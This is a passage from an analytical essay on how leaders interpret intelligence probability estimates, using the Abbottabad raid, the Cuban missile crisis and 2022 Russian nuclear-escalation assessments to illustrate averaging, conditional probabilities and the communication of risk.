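A year later, the White House acted on intelligence with the same label. Israel had warned of an Iranian plot to kill Trump at a NATO summit in Ankara in July 2026. *CIA had 'low confidence' in Iranian threat before Trump switched planes* (2026), a Washington Post story in the Philadelphia Inquirer, quoted an official who called the reports of threats "Israeli-derived, not U.S.-generated, and viewed as low confidence". CIA analysts did not find the intelligence compelling, and the agency told the administration so. Trump still switched planes. He boarded Air Force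 One, secretly left it in a catering truck and flew to Britain on another aircraft.

The precaution may have been reasonable. Suppose the loss from an attack would be 100,000 times as great as the trouble of secretly changing planes. If changing planes would prevent that loss, it is worth doing whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 in 100,000. We can't tell from the official's phrase whether analysts thought the chance was higher or lower than that. They may have thought the plot very unlikely, or they may only have been unable to check it.

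The dispute was also about the source's motives, because some officials believed that Israel shared such warnings as much to shape Trump's decisions as to inform him. Arab News' *US could not verify Israeli warnings of Iran plots against Trump* (2026) described several warnings over the past year that American officials could not independently verify, some of which Israeli officials had given directly to the White House. A warning that justifies changing planes may be far too weak to justify bombing the country named in it, because the break-even probability for an attack is much higher. The leader therefore needs the analysts' probability as well as their confidence rating, and needs both again when someone cites the same warning to support a different decision.

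## Combining estimates that disagree: the 2011 Abbottabad raid

Advisers may each state a clear probability and still disagree, leaving the leader to form one judgment from several estimates. In the spring of 2011, officials gave President Obama estimates ranging from 95 percent down to 30 percent or lower that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama called the odds fifty-fifty and sent in a team of Navy SEALs.

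### Who gave which figure

The CIA found the compound in 2010 by tracking a courier who had worked for bin Laden. Analysts could see a tall man, whom they called "the Pacer", walking in the courtyard, but they couldn't identify him. He might have been bin Laden, another terrorist leader or a rich recluse.

Bowden (2012), in *The point of the spear*, an excerpt from his book on the hunt for bin Laden, wrote that Obama was "only half sure" bin Laden was in Abbottabad when he ordered the raid. Friedman and Zeckhauser summarize the book's account of a key meeting in March. The leader of the CIA team, known as "John", put the chance as high as 95 percent, and Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, put it at 60 percent. Most people put it at about 80 percent, and some put it as low as 40 or even 30 percent. Books by Peter Bergen and David Sanger describe roughly the same range.

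Accounts differ more on individuals' estimates. Kompas (2011) reported two months after the raid that John had rated his confidence as high as 80 percent, not 95. Allison (2012), in *How It Went Down*, put CIA director Leon Panetta at 80 percent and Michael Leiter, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, at 40. He placed Robert Gates, then defense secretary, and Vice President Joe Biden well below that. In an NPR interview, *Myths And Facts About The Osama Bin Laden Raid* (2012), Bowden gave 20 percent as the lowest figure. Officials kept almost no written records because they feared leaks, so these differences may never be settled.

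In late April, the CIA also convened a red team, a group of analysts whose job is to challenge the main view. According to *The Decision in Favor of Operation Neptune Spear* (Hickok, 2014), the team had 48 hours and came up with three alternatives: bin Laden used the compound but wasn't there at the time, another al-Qaeda leader lived there, or the courier had left al-Qaeda and was working for an unknown criminal. The team found the first the most convincing of the three, and its members' own estimates that bin Laden was there ranged from 40 to 60 percent.

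Admiral William McRaven, who planned and commanded the raid, heard Leiter present that range to Obama. When Leiter got to 40 percent, McRaven thought the mission was off, he recalled in CTC Sentinel's *A View from the CT Foxhole*. But at one White House meeting, Leiter called 40 percent "38 percent better than we have ever had before", according to a report by Bob Woodward quoted in emptywheel's *Obama Took Big Risk in Deciding to Go After bin Laden* (2011).

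### Same evidence, different experience

Morell thought the advisers disagreed because of their past experience, not because some of them knew more. "We are all looking at the same things," he told Bowden. Morell had worked on the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, and he reminded the others that the circumstantial case for those weapons had been stronger than the case that bin Laden was in the compound.

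Morell also said that he would not have gone above 60 percent even if a human source had told the CIA directly that bin Laden lived there, according to a passage quoted in Hot Air's *Obama planned to try Bin Laden in federal court if he surrendered* (2012). Taken literally, this is inconsistent, because if strong supporting evidence could not raise his estimate and contrary evidence could lower it, he should already have been below 60. He was probably speaking loosely, but the remark suggests that his 60 was partly a limit on how far he would trust any case of this kind.

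### Averaging and weighting

Suppose Obama had found 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent equally believable. On Friedman and Zeckhauser's approach, he can imagine four urns that contain 40, 60, 80 and 95 red marbles out of 100. He picks an urn without knowing which one it is and draws a marble. His chance of drawing red is

(40 + 60 + 80 + 95) / 4 = 68.75,

or about 69 percent, and they argue that this is the figure he should have used.

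The disputes over who said what make little difference to the average. If the lowest figure was 20 and John said only 80, the average is 60 percent. If the lowest figure was 50, the middle of the red team's range, and John said 95, it is 71 percent. To get 50 percent from the original four figures, Obama would have had to give the 40 about 74 percent of the total weight and split the rest equally among the other three. Friedman and Zeckhauser suspect that he leaned towards caution or defaulted to fifty-fifty, as people often do with complicated questions.

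Obama may also have adjusted for caution a second time. In NPR's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words*, Friedman said Morell had told Obama that he was making his estimate a bit low because of Iraq. Obama then settled on an even lower figure.

Equal weights are right only if the estimates are equally credible. Friedman and Zeckhauser give an example based on a phone call in which the courier said he was "with the same people as before". If he meant al-Qaeda, the chance that bin Laden was in the compound might be 80 percent. If the analysts had misunderstood him, it might be 40. An analyst who finds the first reading twice as credible as the second should weight it twice as heavily:

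(2 × 80 + 40) / 3 = 67 percent.

A leader can use the same method to weight two advisers' estimates, but has to decide whose estimate deserves more weight. John knew the evidence best, but he may have grown attached to his own theory. Morell's memory of Iraq may have been a useful correction or an overreaction to an unrelated case. A record of each person's past forecasts would help, but agencies rarely have one that anyone can score. Friedman and Zeckhauser want the analysts to do the weighting, because analysts know the evidence and each other better than the president does. One person could act as a "synthesizer", who judges how credible each estimate is without making their own.

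Advisers who know that someone will average their figures have a reason to exaggerate. If John believed 80 percent but said 95 to offset the skeptics, he raised the average of the four figures by almost 4 points. Friedman and Zeckhauser think he may have done something like this. The median is harder to manipulate. For these four figures it is 70 percent, whether John says 80, 95 or 100.

### When to discount a red team

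Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the lowest estimate, 40 percent, deserved less weight because it came from a red team told to be skeptical. Halving its weight raises the average from 69 to 73 percent, and leaving it out raises the average to 78 percent.

Whether this is right depends on what the red team was asked to do. WHYY's *Obama's decision-making on bin-Laden raid*, a summary of Bergen's account, says officials wanted every reason to think that bin Laden wasn't there. A figure produced that way may show how strong the opposing case is, but it isn't what anyone believes, so it doesn't belong in an average. Hickok describes a different task, in which the analysts looked for other explanations and then each gave a probability. Those would be sincere estimates by people with no stake in the original theory, and a leader would have no reason to discount them.

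The dates also weaken the argument for discounting the low estimates. According to Hickok, the final red team started work on 25 April, about four weeks after Obama heard estimates of 30 and 40 percent. An earlier red team may have produced those, as Bowden's interview suggests one did for the estimate of 20 percent. But Leiter's own estimate was 40 percent, and he was a senior adviser who later recommended against the raid. If ordinary skeptics gave the low estimates, discounting them as a red team's work would have removed honest dissent from the average.

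A leader can usually find out whether the red team believes its own figure by asking, "Is this the figure you would bet on?" If the answer is no, the team's three alternative explanations are still useful, because analysts can check them one by one.

### Shared and separate evidence

An average can also be too cautious. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both think there is a 5 percent chance that a country will attack its neighbor this year. One learns that the country is secretly importing large quantities of arms and raises the estimate to 30 percent. The other learns that the country's air force is holding large, unannounced exercises and raises it to 40 percent. The average is 35 percent, but if each had known what the other knew, both would have gone higher.

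We can work out roughly how much higher by using odds. A 5 percent chance is odds of 1 to 19. The first analyst's news raised the odds to 3 to 7, which multiplied them by about 8.1. The second analyst's news raised them to 2 to 3, which multiplied them by about 12.7. If the two signs are independent of each other, someone who knows both should multiply the starting odds by both numbers:

1/19 × 8.1 × 12.7 ≈ 5.4.

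Odds of 5.4 to 1 are a probability of about 84 percent, far above either analyst's estimate.

When forecasts are pooled, the average should move away from the probability the forecasters started with. People often use a simpler correction and move it away from 50 percent, which works when the forecasters started near 50. If two advisers each start at 50 percent and reach 80 on separate evidence, their combined estimate should be 94 percent. But in the example of the two analysts, moving the average of 35 away from 50 would lower it when it should rise.

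When advisers have the same evidence, their average estimate should stay as it is. If they all reach 80 percent after the same CIA briefing, any mistake in the briefing affects everyone's estimate. This was roughly Obama's situation, if Morell was right. Secrecy made it worse, because Gates and Secretary of State Hillary Clinton had to come to the meetings without their staffs, who might have noticed something new. Having many advisers at 80 percent was therefore a reason to keep the combined estimate near 70 percent rather than raise it to 94.

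In the NPR interview, Friedman suggested that the analysts could have told Obama that the chance bin Laden was in the compound was 65 percent, that individual estimates ran from 40 to 95 percent, and that more intelligence was unlikely to change this soon. The interviewer objected that a president would immediately want to know who had given the low figures. Friedman agreed, and thought a president should want to know.

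### What Obama meant by "fifty-fifty"

Besides complaining that the probabilities "disguised uncertainty", Obama said that the discussion had produced "not more certainty but more confusion".

Kay and King argue in *The Point Of Probabilities* that by "fifty-fifty" Obama meant only that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was in the compound. They criticize Friedman and Zeckhauser for treating the phrase as a probability of 0.5. In their view, Obama was right to set his advisers' estimates aside, because averaging them would have produced a more precise-looking number without reducing his uncertainty.

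Obama does not seem to have cared much about the exact probability, since he gave different figures for it. He told CBS a few days after the raid that it had been "a 55-45 situation", and Gates remembers him calling it "a 50/50 crapshoot any way you look at it", according to Perry in *Lessons from the Osama bin Laden raid*.

But Obama also said things that are hard to read as anything but probabilities. Hickok quotes him as saying, "I thought it was just 50-50 that bin Laden was there". In his memoir, quoted in *Obama was ‘50-50’ certain about OBL’s presence in Abbottabad* (Ahmad, 2020), Obama writes that for Clinton the raid was "a 51–49 call". Her figure, unlike his, described how close she found the decision, and bin Laden's presence was only one part of that. Kay and King are probably right about Obama's attitude to the figures, but wrong that he had no probability in mind.

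Bowden's interview suggests a reading between the two. He said that Obama had concluded fairly early that the case was basically 50-50, and that if he ordered the raid, he would do so on that basis. Obama seems to have been testing whether the raid was worth ordering at 50 percent. If it was, it was also worth ordering at 60 or 80, and he didn't need his advisers to agree on the probability.

### Why a raid and not an air strike

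Obama had two main alternatives to the raid. B-2 bombers could drop 32 bombs of 2,000 pounds each on the compound, which would also kill the roughly 20 women and children there and perhaps some of the neighbors. A drone could fire at the Pacer on his daily walk, but it might miss. Both options avoided risking American troops on the ground, but neither would confirm who had died. Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that without bin Laden's body and DNA, al-Qaeda could claim forever that the Americans had got the wrong man. An air strike would also have destroyed or left behind any documents in the house.

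The options differed most if bin Laden wasn't there. In a raid, the SEALs would have found out quickly, and McRaven intended to get them out. With an air strike, the United States would have blown up a house in Pakistan and been unable to explain why, a problem Obama raises in his memoir.

Suppose a leader strongly wants to avoid losing troops. If bin Laden is in the house, the leader values a raid at 40 and an air strike at 50, allowing for the chance that either goes wrong. If someone else is in the house, a raid counts as a loss of 30 and an air strike counts as a loss of 60. Doing nothing counts as zero.

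| Chance that bin Laden is there | Whose figure | Raid | Air strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Leiter | −2 | −16 |
| 50% | Obama | 5 | −5 |
| 69% | Average of the four | 18.3 | 15.9 |
| 95% | John | 36.5 | 44.5 |

With these invented values, the raid is the best option if the chance that bin Laden is in the compound is between about 43 and 75 percent. Obama's estimate of 50 percent and Friedman and Zeckhauser's 69 percent lead to the same choice, so his mistake, if he made one, did no harm. This supports Kay and King, as do the reasons Obama gave for rejecting an air strike. He worried about proof, evidence and civilians, and none of these concerns depends on whether the chance is 50 or 69 percent.

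But the leader in the table can't ignore the figures altogether. At John's 95 percent the air strike is better, and at Leiter's 40 percent the leader should order neither the strike nor the raid. Obama wouldn't have sent the SEALs to a house just because a tall man lived there. A leader who acts without knowing still has to judge that the chance is high enough, and Kay and King don't explain how to judge that without percentages. A leader who values proof as highly as Mullen did would prefer the raid to the air strike at any probability, but would still have to decide whether to do either.

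### The odds that the raid would work

All these percentages were about whether bin Laden was in the house, which was a separate question from whether the SEALs could reach him and get out. Obama separated the two when he met the SEALs afterwards, telling them he had had "fifty-fifty confidence" that bin Laden was there but 100 percent confidence in them, according to a second Kompas (2011) story.

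Gates brought up two earlier raids that had failed for these different reasons. In 1970, American troops raided the Son Tay prison camp in North Vietnam and performed well, but the camp held no American prisoners. In 1980, the hostages in Tehran were at the embassy, but the rescue mission ended in disaster after helicopters broke down and one crashed into a refueling plane.

A leader has to multiply the chance that the target is there by the chance that the raid will succeed if he is. If there was a 69 percent chance that bin Laden was in Abbottabad, and an 80 percent chance that the SEALs would capture or kill him if he was, the overall chance of success was 0.69 × 0.80, or 55 percent. With Obama's estimate of a 50 percent chance that bin Laden was there, it was 40 percent.

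Hickok reports that under McRaven, the share of special operations missions in Afghanistan that got their target rose from 35 percent to more than 80 percent. Some of the failures were presumably cases where the target wasn't there, so multiplying that success rate by the chance that bin Laden was in Abbottabad would count the risk of an empty house twice.

When Obama asked McRaven whether he could carry out the mission, McRaven said he didn't know and needed three weeks to rehearse it. He gave a firm yes only after a full dress rehearsal. He also said he would plan the raid the same way whether or not bin Laden was there, so the argument about the intelligence didn't affect his judgment of the raid.

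### Why bin Laden's presence didn't prove John right

Bin Laden was there, and the SEALs killed him. John's estimate of 95 percent therefore gets a Brier score of 0.0025, Morell's 60 gets 0.16, Obama's 50 gets 0.25 and Leiter's 40 gets 0.36. But when an event happens, whoever gave the highest figure always gets the best (lowest) score. An adviser who had been certain about every lead since bin Laden disappeared in 2001 would have beaten all four on this one, despite having been wrong about every earlier lead.

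A single success is weak evidence of which figure was better. Suppose an observer thought beforehand that John's 95 percent and Morell's 60 percent were equally likely to be the right figure for evidence of this kind. Finding bin Laden there should raise the observer's probability that John's figure was right from 50 percent to 95 / (95 + 60), or 61 percent.

The outcome could also easily have been different. On 25 April, a week before the raid, WikiLeaks published secret files from Guantánamo, one of which linked bin Laden's courier to Abbottabad. As Allison points out, if bin Laden's protectors had read that file closely, the SEALs might have found an empty house. The raid also nearly failed when a helicopter hit the compound wall. Mullen credited the pilot's landing with saving the mission.

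If bin Laden had fled that week, people would probably now cite John's 95 percent as an example of overconfidence, even though he would have had the same evidence in March and reasoned from it the same way. Only his record on other judgments he was equally sure of could show whether the 95 percent was justified.

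## Estimating the risk of nuclear escalation: Cuba in 1962 and Ukraine in 2022

In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island until Moscow agreed to remove them. President Kennedy later put the odds of war at "between one out of three and even". In 2022, American intelligence analysts told President Biden there was about a 50 percent chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Neither figure was an estimate of the chance of nuclear war, although people often quote both that way.

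### Kennedy's odds and Bundy's

Kennedy's figure comes from a biography that Theodore Sorensen, his speechwriter and counsel, published in 1965, after Kennedy's death. According to Sorensen, Kennedy was recalling after the crisis how likely it had seemed to him at the time that the Soviets would go all the way to war.

Kennedy was also talking about war, which might not have become nuclear. Later writers often blur this distinction. A researcher quoted in *How can we predict a nuclear war* says Kennedy was up to 50 percent confident of nuclear war. The Harvard Gazette (2007) attributes the same odds to "historians", which suggests a scholarly consensus, although the odds come from one man's memory.

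McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, attended the same meetings and later put the risk of nuclear escalation at no more than about one in a hundred. He thought both leaders were prudent and in control of their forces. He was still optimistic in 1989, believing that the chance of nuclear war had fallen with each decade since 1945, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents*.

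Kennedy's and Bundy's figures can't be compared directly because Kennedy was estimating the chance of war and Bundy the chance of nuclear war. If Bundy had accepted a 40 percent chance of war, his 1 percent would imply that only one such war in forty would have become nuclear (0.01 / 0.40 = 0.025). This is hard to believe of a war fought over nuclear missiles, so Bundy probably thought war itself was much less likely than Kennedy did.

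Both men made their estimates without knowing some of the most important facts. The Joint Chiefs had assured Kennedy that there were no nuclear warheads in Cuba, but "they were wrong", Sorensen said in Time. At later reunions of participants, Americans learned that the Soviets had deployed short-range nuclear missiles to use against an invasion. The Harvard Gazette reports that Soviet field commanders could fire them without further orders from Moscow. Soviet documents make this less certain, because they show that Moscow repeated its ban on using nuclear weapons without its approval on 27 October. But the commanders may still have been physically able to fire the missiles, and most of Kennedy's advisers had pressed him to bomb the missile sites and then invade.

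Also on 27 October, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine, B-59, surface. Their crews didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer on board the submarine, the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo before others calmed him down. Historians still dispute how close he came to firing it.

These discoveries mainly raise the estimated chance that a war would have become nuclear. If there was a 40 percent chance of war and a 30 percent chance that a war would become nuclear, the overall risk of nuclear war was 12 percent, far above Bundy's figure. But other discoveries make war itself look less likely. In 1987, Dean Rusk revealed that Kennedy had prepared a way to publicly trade American missiles in Turkey for the ones in Cuba if necessary. Later judgments tend to describe the danger without putting a number on it. The Arms Control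 Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* concludes that the United States and the Soviet Union came dangerously close to war, which could too easily have become an all-out nuclear exchange.

### The 2022 estimate

In September 2022, Ukrainian forces routed Russian troops around Kharkiv, in the northeast, and were advancing on Kherson, in the south. On 21 September, President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would use all its weapons to defend its territory and added, "This is not a bluff."

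The Americans had also intercepted Russian military communications. *Biden's Armageddon Moment* (Sanger, 2024) reports that one of Russia's most senior commanders discussed the logistics of detonating a nuclear weapon on the battlefield. Other conversations involved the units that would move or deploy the weapons, though the Americans saw no weapons being moved.

Intelligence officials then told Biden that the chance of nuclear use would be about 50 percent if the Russian army suffered a disaster. Three accounts differ on what kind of disaster they meant. One is from Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, in The Dartmouth's *Jake Sullivan thinks ‘a lot’ about what ‘we could’ve done differently’* (2025). Another is from Bob Woodward's book *War*, as reported in ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*. The third is in Perkovich's *How to Assess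 Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century* (2026).

| Account | Who made the estimate | Condition | Chance of nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan, in The Dartmouth | Biden's "leading intelligence professionals" | Russian lines collapse catastrophically | 50-50 |
| Sanger | The CIA | Ukrainians break Russian lines and seem about to try to retake Crimea | Perhaps 50% or higher |
| Woodward, in ABC News | US intelligence | Ukrainians surround 30,000 Russian troops in Kherson | 50% |
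| Perkovich | US intelligence agencies | Russian lines fail dramatically and control of Crimea is in doubt | Up to 50% |

Sullivan's is the only first-hand account in the table, but he gave it three years later. The differences between the accounts matter because the Ukrainians could have surrounded the troops in Kherson within weeks, while a threat to Crimea would have required a much larger Russian defeat.

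The administration was also divided over the danger. *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says* (Bugos, 2022) reports that the National Intelligence Council separately analyzed senior Russian officials' discussions of using nuclear weapons, and that American officials disagreed about what the analysis meant. *The Fall Crisis of 2022* (Kühn, 2025) attributes the assessment of heightened risk to only "parts of" the administration.

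### What Biden did with it

Sullivan had set up a team in May to plan for unlikely disasters, and it had already written a playbook of responses to a nuclear attack. Woodward reports in *Excerpts From 'War'* that Sullivan now met secretly at the Pentagon with Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to work through moves and countermoves. The options ranged from a warning shot that killed nobody to a conventional strike inside Russia. Biden told his advisers that he would not respond with nuclear weapons if Russia used them on the battlefield in Ukraine.

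Officials also warned Moscow directly. On 21 October, Austin told his Russian counterpart that if Russia used a nuclear weapon, the United States would reconsider its limits on the weapons it gave Ukraine. The Americans also wanted China's president, Xi Jinping, to discourage Putin, and Xi publicly opposed nuclear use. In mid-November, CIA director William Burns met Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, and described the consequences of using a nuclear weapon. Burns told Sanger that Naryshkin swore Putin did not intend to use one.

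Sullivan says the United States kept sending weapons to Ukraine throughout. But according to *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025), Secretary of State Antony Blinken acknowledged in early 2025 that the United States was reluctant to send long-range weapons partly because it feared nuclear use.

### How the "if" gets lost

The 50 percent was a *conditional probability*, the chance of one event assuming that another has happened. People often drop the condition when they repeat such a figure. In CBS News' *Bob Woodward on "War"*, Woodward said US intelligence had concluded "there was a 50 percent chance", and only the presenter mentioned a rout. An interviewer on PBS said the chances had risen from 5 to 10 to 50 percent, without mentioning any condition. This omission makes the increase hard to interpret. If the first two figures were overall chances and the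 third applied only after a defeat, part of the increase came from adding the condition.

The overall chance also depends on how likely the collapse is and on what Russia might do without one. Suppose the chance of a collapse is 20 percent, and the chance of nuclear use is 50 percent if Russian lines collapse and 1 percent if they don't. The overall risk is

0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.108,

or about 11 percent. If the chance of a collapse is only 10 percent, the overall risk is about 6 percent, and if it is 60 percent, the risk is about 30 percent. The analysts' "50 percent" is the same in all three cases.

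A leader deciding how much to spend on preparing for a nuclear attack needs the overall figure, but one deciding whether to send Ukraine more weapons also needs the conditional figures, because the weapons could change the chance of a collapse. If they raised that chance from 20 to 40 percent, the overall risk would rise by roughly 10 points, to 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.01, or about 21 percent. Milley called it "the nuclear paradox" that the better the Ukrainians did, the more likely Putin was to threaten to use a nuclear bomb or move toward using one.

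This distinction makes Biden's public remarks easier to understand. On 6 October, he told Democratic donors that there was a direct threat of nuclear use "if in fact things continue down the path they've been going", and spoke of "Armageddon". Fortune (2022) reported that US officials had said that week that they had seen no change in Russia's nuclear forces. A few days later, Biden said he didn't think Putin would use a nuclear weapon. These remarks are consistent, since he could have believed that nuclear use was unlikely overall but that the risk would be very high after a Russian collapse.

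### Who thought the risk was lower

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, was skeptical of an immediate threat in The Moscow Times (2022). Western agencies had seen no sign that Russia was deploying nuclear weapons, and Putin would have to cross several lines before he could order a strike. According to *Nuclear risk during the Russo-Ukrainian war (2022–present)*, the historian Lawrence Freedman also thought the risk was low, because Putin would reserve nuclear weapons for an existential threat to the state.

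Neither argument necessarily contradicts the 50 percent estimate. Freedman could have accepted it if he thought either that a collapse was unlikely or that Putin would see the loss of Crimea as an existential threat. A critic who rejects the estimate has to argue that Putin would probably have accepted even a catastrophic defeat without using a nuclear weapon.

Podvig's point about deployment is also weaker than it seems. A senior American official quoted in ABC17 News' *US prepared ‘rigorously’ for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine* said the United States might not have detected preparations to use one or a few small weapons.

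Other critics object mainly to how the West responded. Desyatnikov (2026), in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, argues that the threats were hollow but still limited military aid under Biden. Burns took a middle position in September 2024, saying that there had been "a genuine risk" in the fall of 2022 but that he had never thought the United States should be "unnecessarily intimidated" by it. The Washington Times (2024) reported that he had never believed the prospect was realistic, almost the opposite of what he said about the risk.

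Some people thought the danger was greater than Western governments realized. In *Tempting Armageddon*, Conetta (2023) called the probability "conditionally modest" but rising as Ukrainian forces pushed towards Crimea.

### Why nobody can check the figure

There is no base rate for what a nuclear-armed state does when its army collapses. Kwong and colleagues note that only one war has included nuclear attacks, and that Japan didn't know the weapons existed, so the threat of them could not have coerced it into surrendering before they were used. Scoring many forecasts together partly answers the objection that a unique event has no probability, but it doesn't help much when almost every forecast is about something that has never happened.

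The absence of nuclear use since 1945 is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If the risk had been 1 percent every year, there would still have been a 44 percent chance of getting through the 81 years to 2026 without nuclear use. At 0.1 percent, the chance would have been 92 percent. The record is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5 percent, which would have left less than a 2 percent chance of avoiding nuclear use for that long, but it is weak evidence for choosing between 1 percent and 0.1 percent.

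Hellman suggests also learning from near misses. He compares each year without nuclear war to a coin toss that landed tails, and argues that we should pay attention to whether the coin first teetered on its edge, as it did in 1962. This uses more of the evidence, but somebody has to judge how close each near miss came to nuclear war, and the dispute over B-59 shows how hard that can be.

Without a base rate, skilled forecasters disagree enormously. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of being killed within the next month by a Russian nuclear weapon exploding over London. Kwong and colleagues report that the highest estimate was 0.02 percent and the lowest was 0.000000005 percent, about four million times smaller.

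Kwong and colleagues then held three workshops in 2024, in which 36 experts estimated how hypothetical crises with North Korea, Russia and China might escalate. Each crisis began with 25 deaths, and the experts estimated the chance of moving from each stage to the next, such as from a nuclear alert to nuclear use in the region. For one of the China crises, their estimates of the chance of a nuclear attack on a US state varied by twenty orders of magnitude, and the type of expertise made no difference to the estimates. Averaging these estimates, as one might average estimates of the chance that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad house, would produce a number that depended almost entirely on the highest few.

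The experts' estimates were more useful for comparing ways to reduce the risk. They implied that if the adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40 to 45 percent chance that it would do so before 100 people had died. Kwong and colleagues therefore recommend more work on preventing early alerts, which people can support without agreeing on the chance of nuclear war.

Perkovich offers questions to help analysts judge a particular threat. For statements, they include whether the speaker can order a launch, whether there is a clear demand, and whether the country's losses meet its own criteria for nuclear use. For military actions, they include whether the actions are secret and rare, and whether they look more like preparing an attack than protecting the weapons. Voice of America counted 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between February 2022 and December 2024, but Perkovich considers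 only the one in September and October 2022 serious. His judgment relies partly on the same intelligence that Biden received, so it isn't an independent check on the 50 percent estimate.

Leaders also change the outcome when they act on a warning. The Americans warned Putin, and Russia withdrew from Kherson in November before the Ukrainians could surround its troops, so the condition in Woodward's account was never met and the estimate can't be scored. The risk may have been real and the warnings may have deterred Putin, but the result would have looked the same if he had never intended to use a nuclear weapon. Kühn concludes that without verifiable evidence, all the major theories of why states don't use nuclear weapons can to some degree explain what happened.

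Analysts can reduce this problem by writing down, before the leader acts, their estimates of the risk if the government does nothing more and the risk if it issues the warning. This stops people from later treating a peaceful outcome as proof that the first estimate was too high, though it won't show which estimate was right.

### How repeated risks add up

A leader may accept a 10 percent risk of nuclear use because the crisis will probably end peacefully. But the risk builds up over repeated crises. Over five crises at 10 percent each, the chance that at least one leads to nuclear use is 41 percent.

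This assumes that the crises are independent and that the risk is 10 percent each time. If analysts think the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent in every crisis or 19 percent in every crisis, the chance over five crises is 35 percent, which is lower but still far above 10 percent.

Experience can make leaders too confident. Even if each crisis carries a 10 percent risk of nuclear escalation, there is a 66 percent chance that the first four all end peacefully. A leader who takes four peaceful outcomes as proof that brinkmanship is safe may take more risks in the fifth crisis.

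### Treating small chances as zero or as certain

People tend to misjudge a small chance of disaster, either by rounding it down to zero or by reacting so strongly to the disaster that they hardly consider its probability. In an interview with Persuasion, Sullivan said he had encountered both reactions over Ukraine. Some people thought supporting Ukraine would lead to World War III, while others put the chance of nuclear escalation at "0%".

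The psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee demonstrated the second mistake in 2001. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1 percent and only $10 when it was 99 percent. When the threat was losing $20, the medians were $1 and $18. Perkovich thinks nuclear threats work similarly, by exploiting fear of the horror itself more than any calculation of probability and consequences.

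Blinken's defense of American caution shows how this can affect policy. He said that "even if the possibility went from 5 to 15 per cent", nothing was more serious when it came to nuclear weapons. But the same argument would apply to a rise from 5 to 6 percent, which could call for a different decision. Suppose nuclear use would mean a loss of 1,000, and sending the long-range weapons would bring a gain of 50 apart from the nuclear risk. If sending them raised the probability of nuclear use by 10 points, the expected loss would be 100 and the leader should hold them back, but if it raised the probability by only one point, the expected loss would be 10 and the leader should send them.

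Rounding down can be just as harmful. Kwong and colleagues cite a history of the Cuban crisis by James Blight and David Welch, who found that "hawks" preferred whatever was most likely to get the missiles out, even at a small risk of disaster, while "doves" put minimizing that risk ahead of choosing the most effective plan. Both groups needed to know how large the risk was and how much success was worth.

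Presenting small risks as counts makes these mistakes less likely. For the Ukraine example, a briefer could say, "Imagine 100 situations like this one. Russian lines collapse in 20, and Russia uses a nuclear weapon in 10 of those. It also uses one in about 1 of the other 80, for a total of about 11." The listener hears the risk if Russian lines collapse together with the overall risk. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1995 that people solved problems involving conditional probabilities much more often when they got counts instead of percentages.

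For risks that recur, it helps to give the figure over a longer period. In a 1978 study by Paul Slovic and colleagues, 39 percent of people told the lifetime risk of a fatal car accident said they would use seat belts, compared with 10 percent of those told the risk per trip. Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* recommends a "time horizon", which expresses a yearly risk of 0.1 percent as 1,000 years. But a leader may find 1,000 years reassuring, so it is better to add that the risk over a century is about 10 percent.

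When comparing two small risks, a briefer should also use the same denominator. The risks are easier to compare as "10 in 1,000" and "50 in 1,000" than as "1 in 100" and "1 in 20". These studies mostly tested students and other members of the public, and a president in a nuclear crisis may react differently.

None of this makes the estimate more reliable. If qualified analysts put the risk of a plan anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the briefer should give that range and say which side of the break-even probability most of their estimates fall on. In the earlier example, where a wider war counted as a loss of 980, the break-even probability was 2 percent, which is inside this range. The leader then has good reason to look for a version of the plan that is less likely to provoke the enemy, even if it achieves somewhat less.

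## Giving odds under stress and time pressure

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy had thirteen days to question his advisers and change his mind. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, estimated that missiles launched from Soviet territory would leave a president only 14 to 21 minutes to decide. Missiles from a submarine a thousand miles offshore would leave three minutes at most, and possibly none. Advisers feel stress in both situations, but when they have only minutes, they can't correct an estimate the next day.

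### What stress does to judgment

Stress can make people settle on an answer too early. In one experiment, 101 undergraduates solved decision problems on a computer with no deadline, some under stress and some not. The stressed students more often answered before looking at every option, and they went through the options less systematically. A duty officer who does the same may stop at "missile attack" without considering a computer fault. A deadline also draws some of people's attention to the clock, but it can push them to act when they would otherwise delay.

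*The Effects of Acute Stress on Core Executive Functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) combined the results of many experiments and found that stress impaired working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and cognitive flexibility (switching between ways of thinking). A stressed listener will therefore probably struggle to combine several probabilities, and may cling to a first impression.

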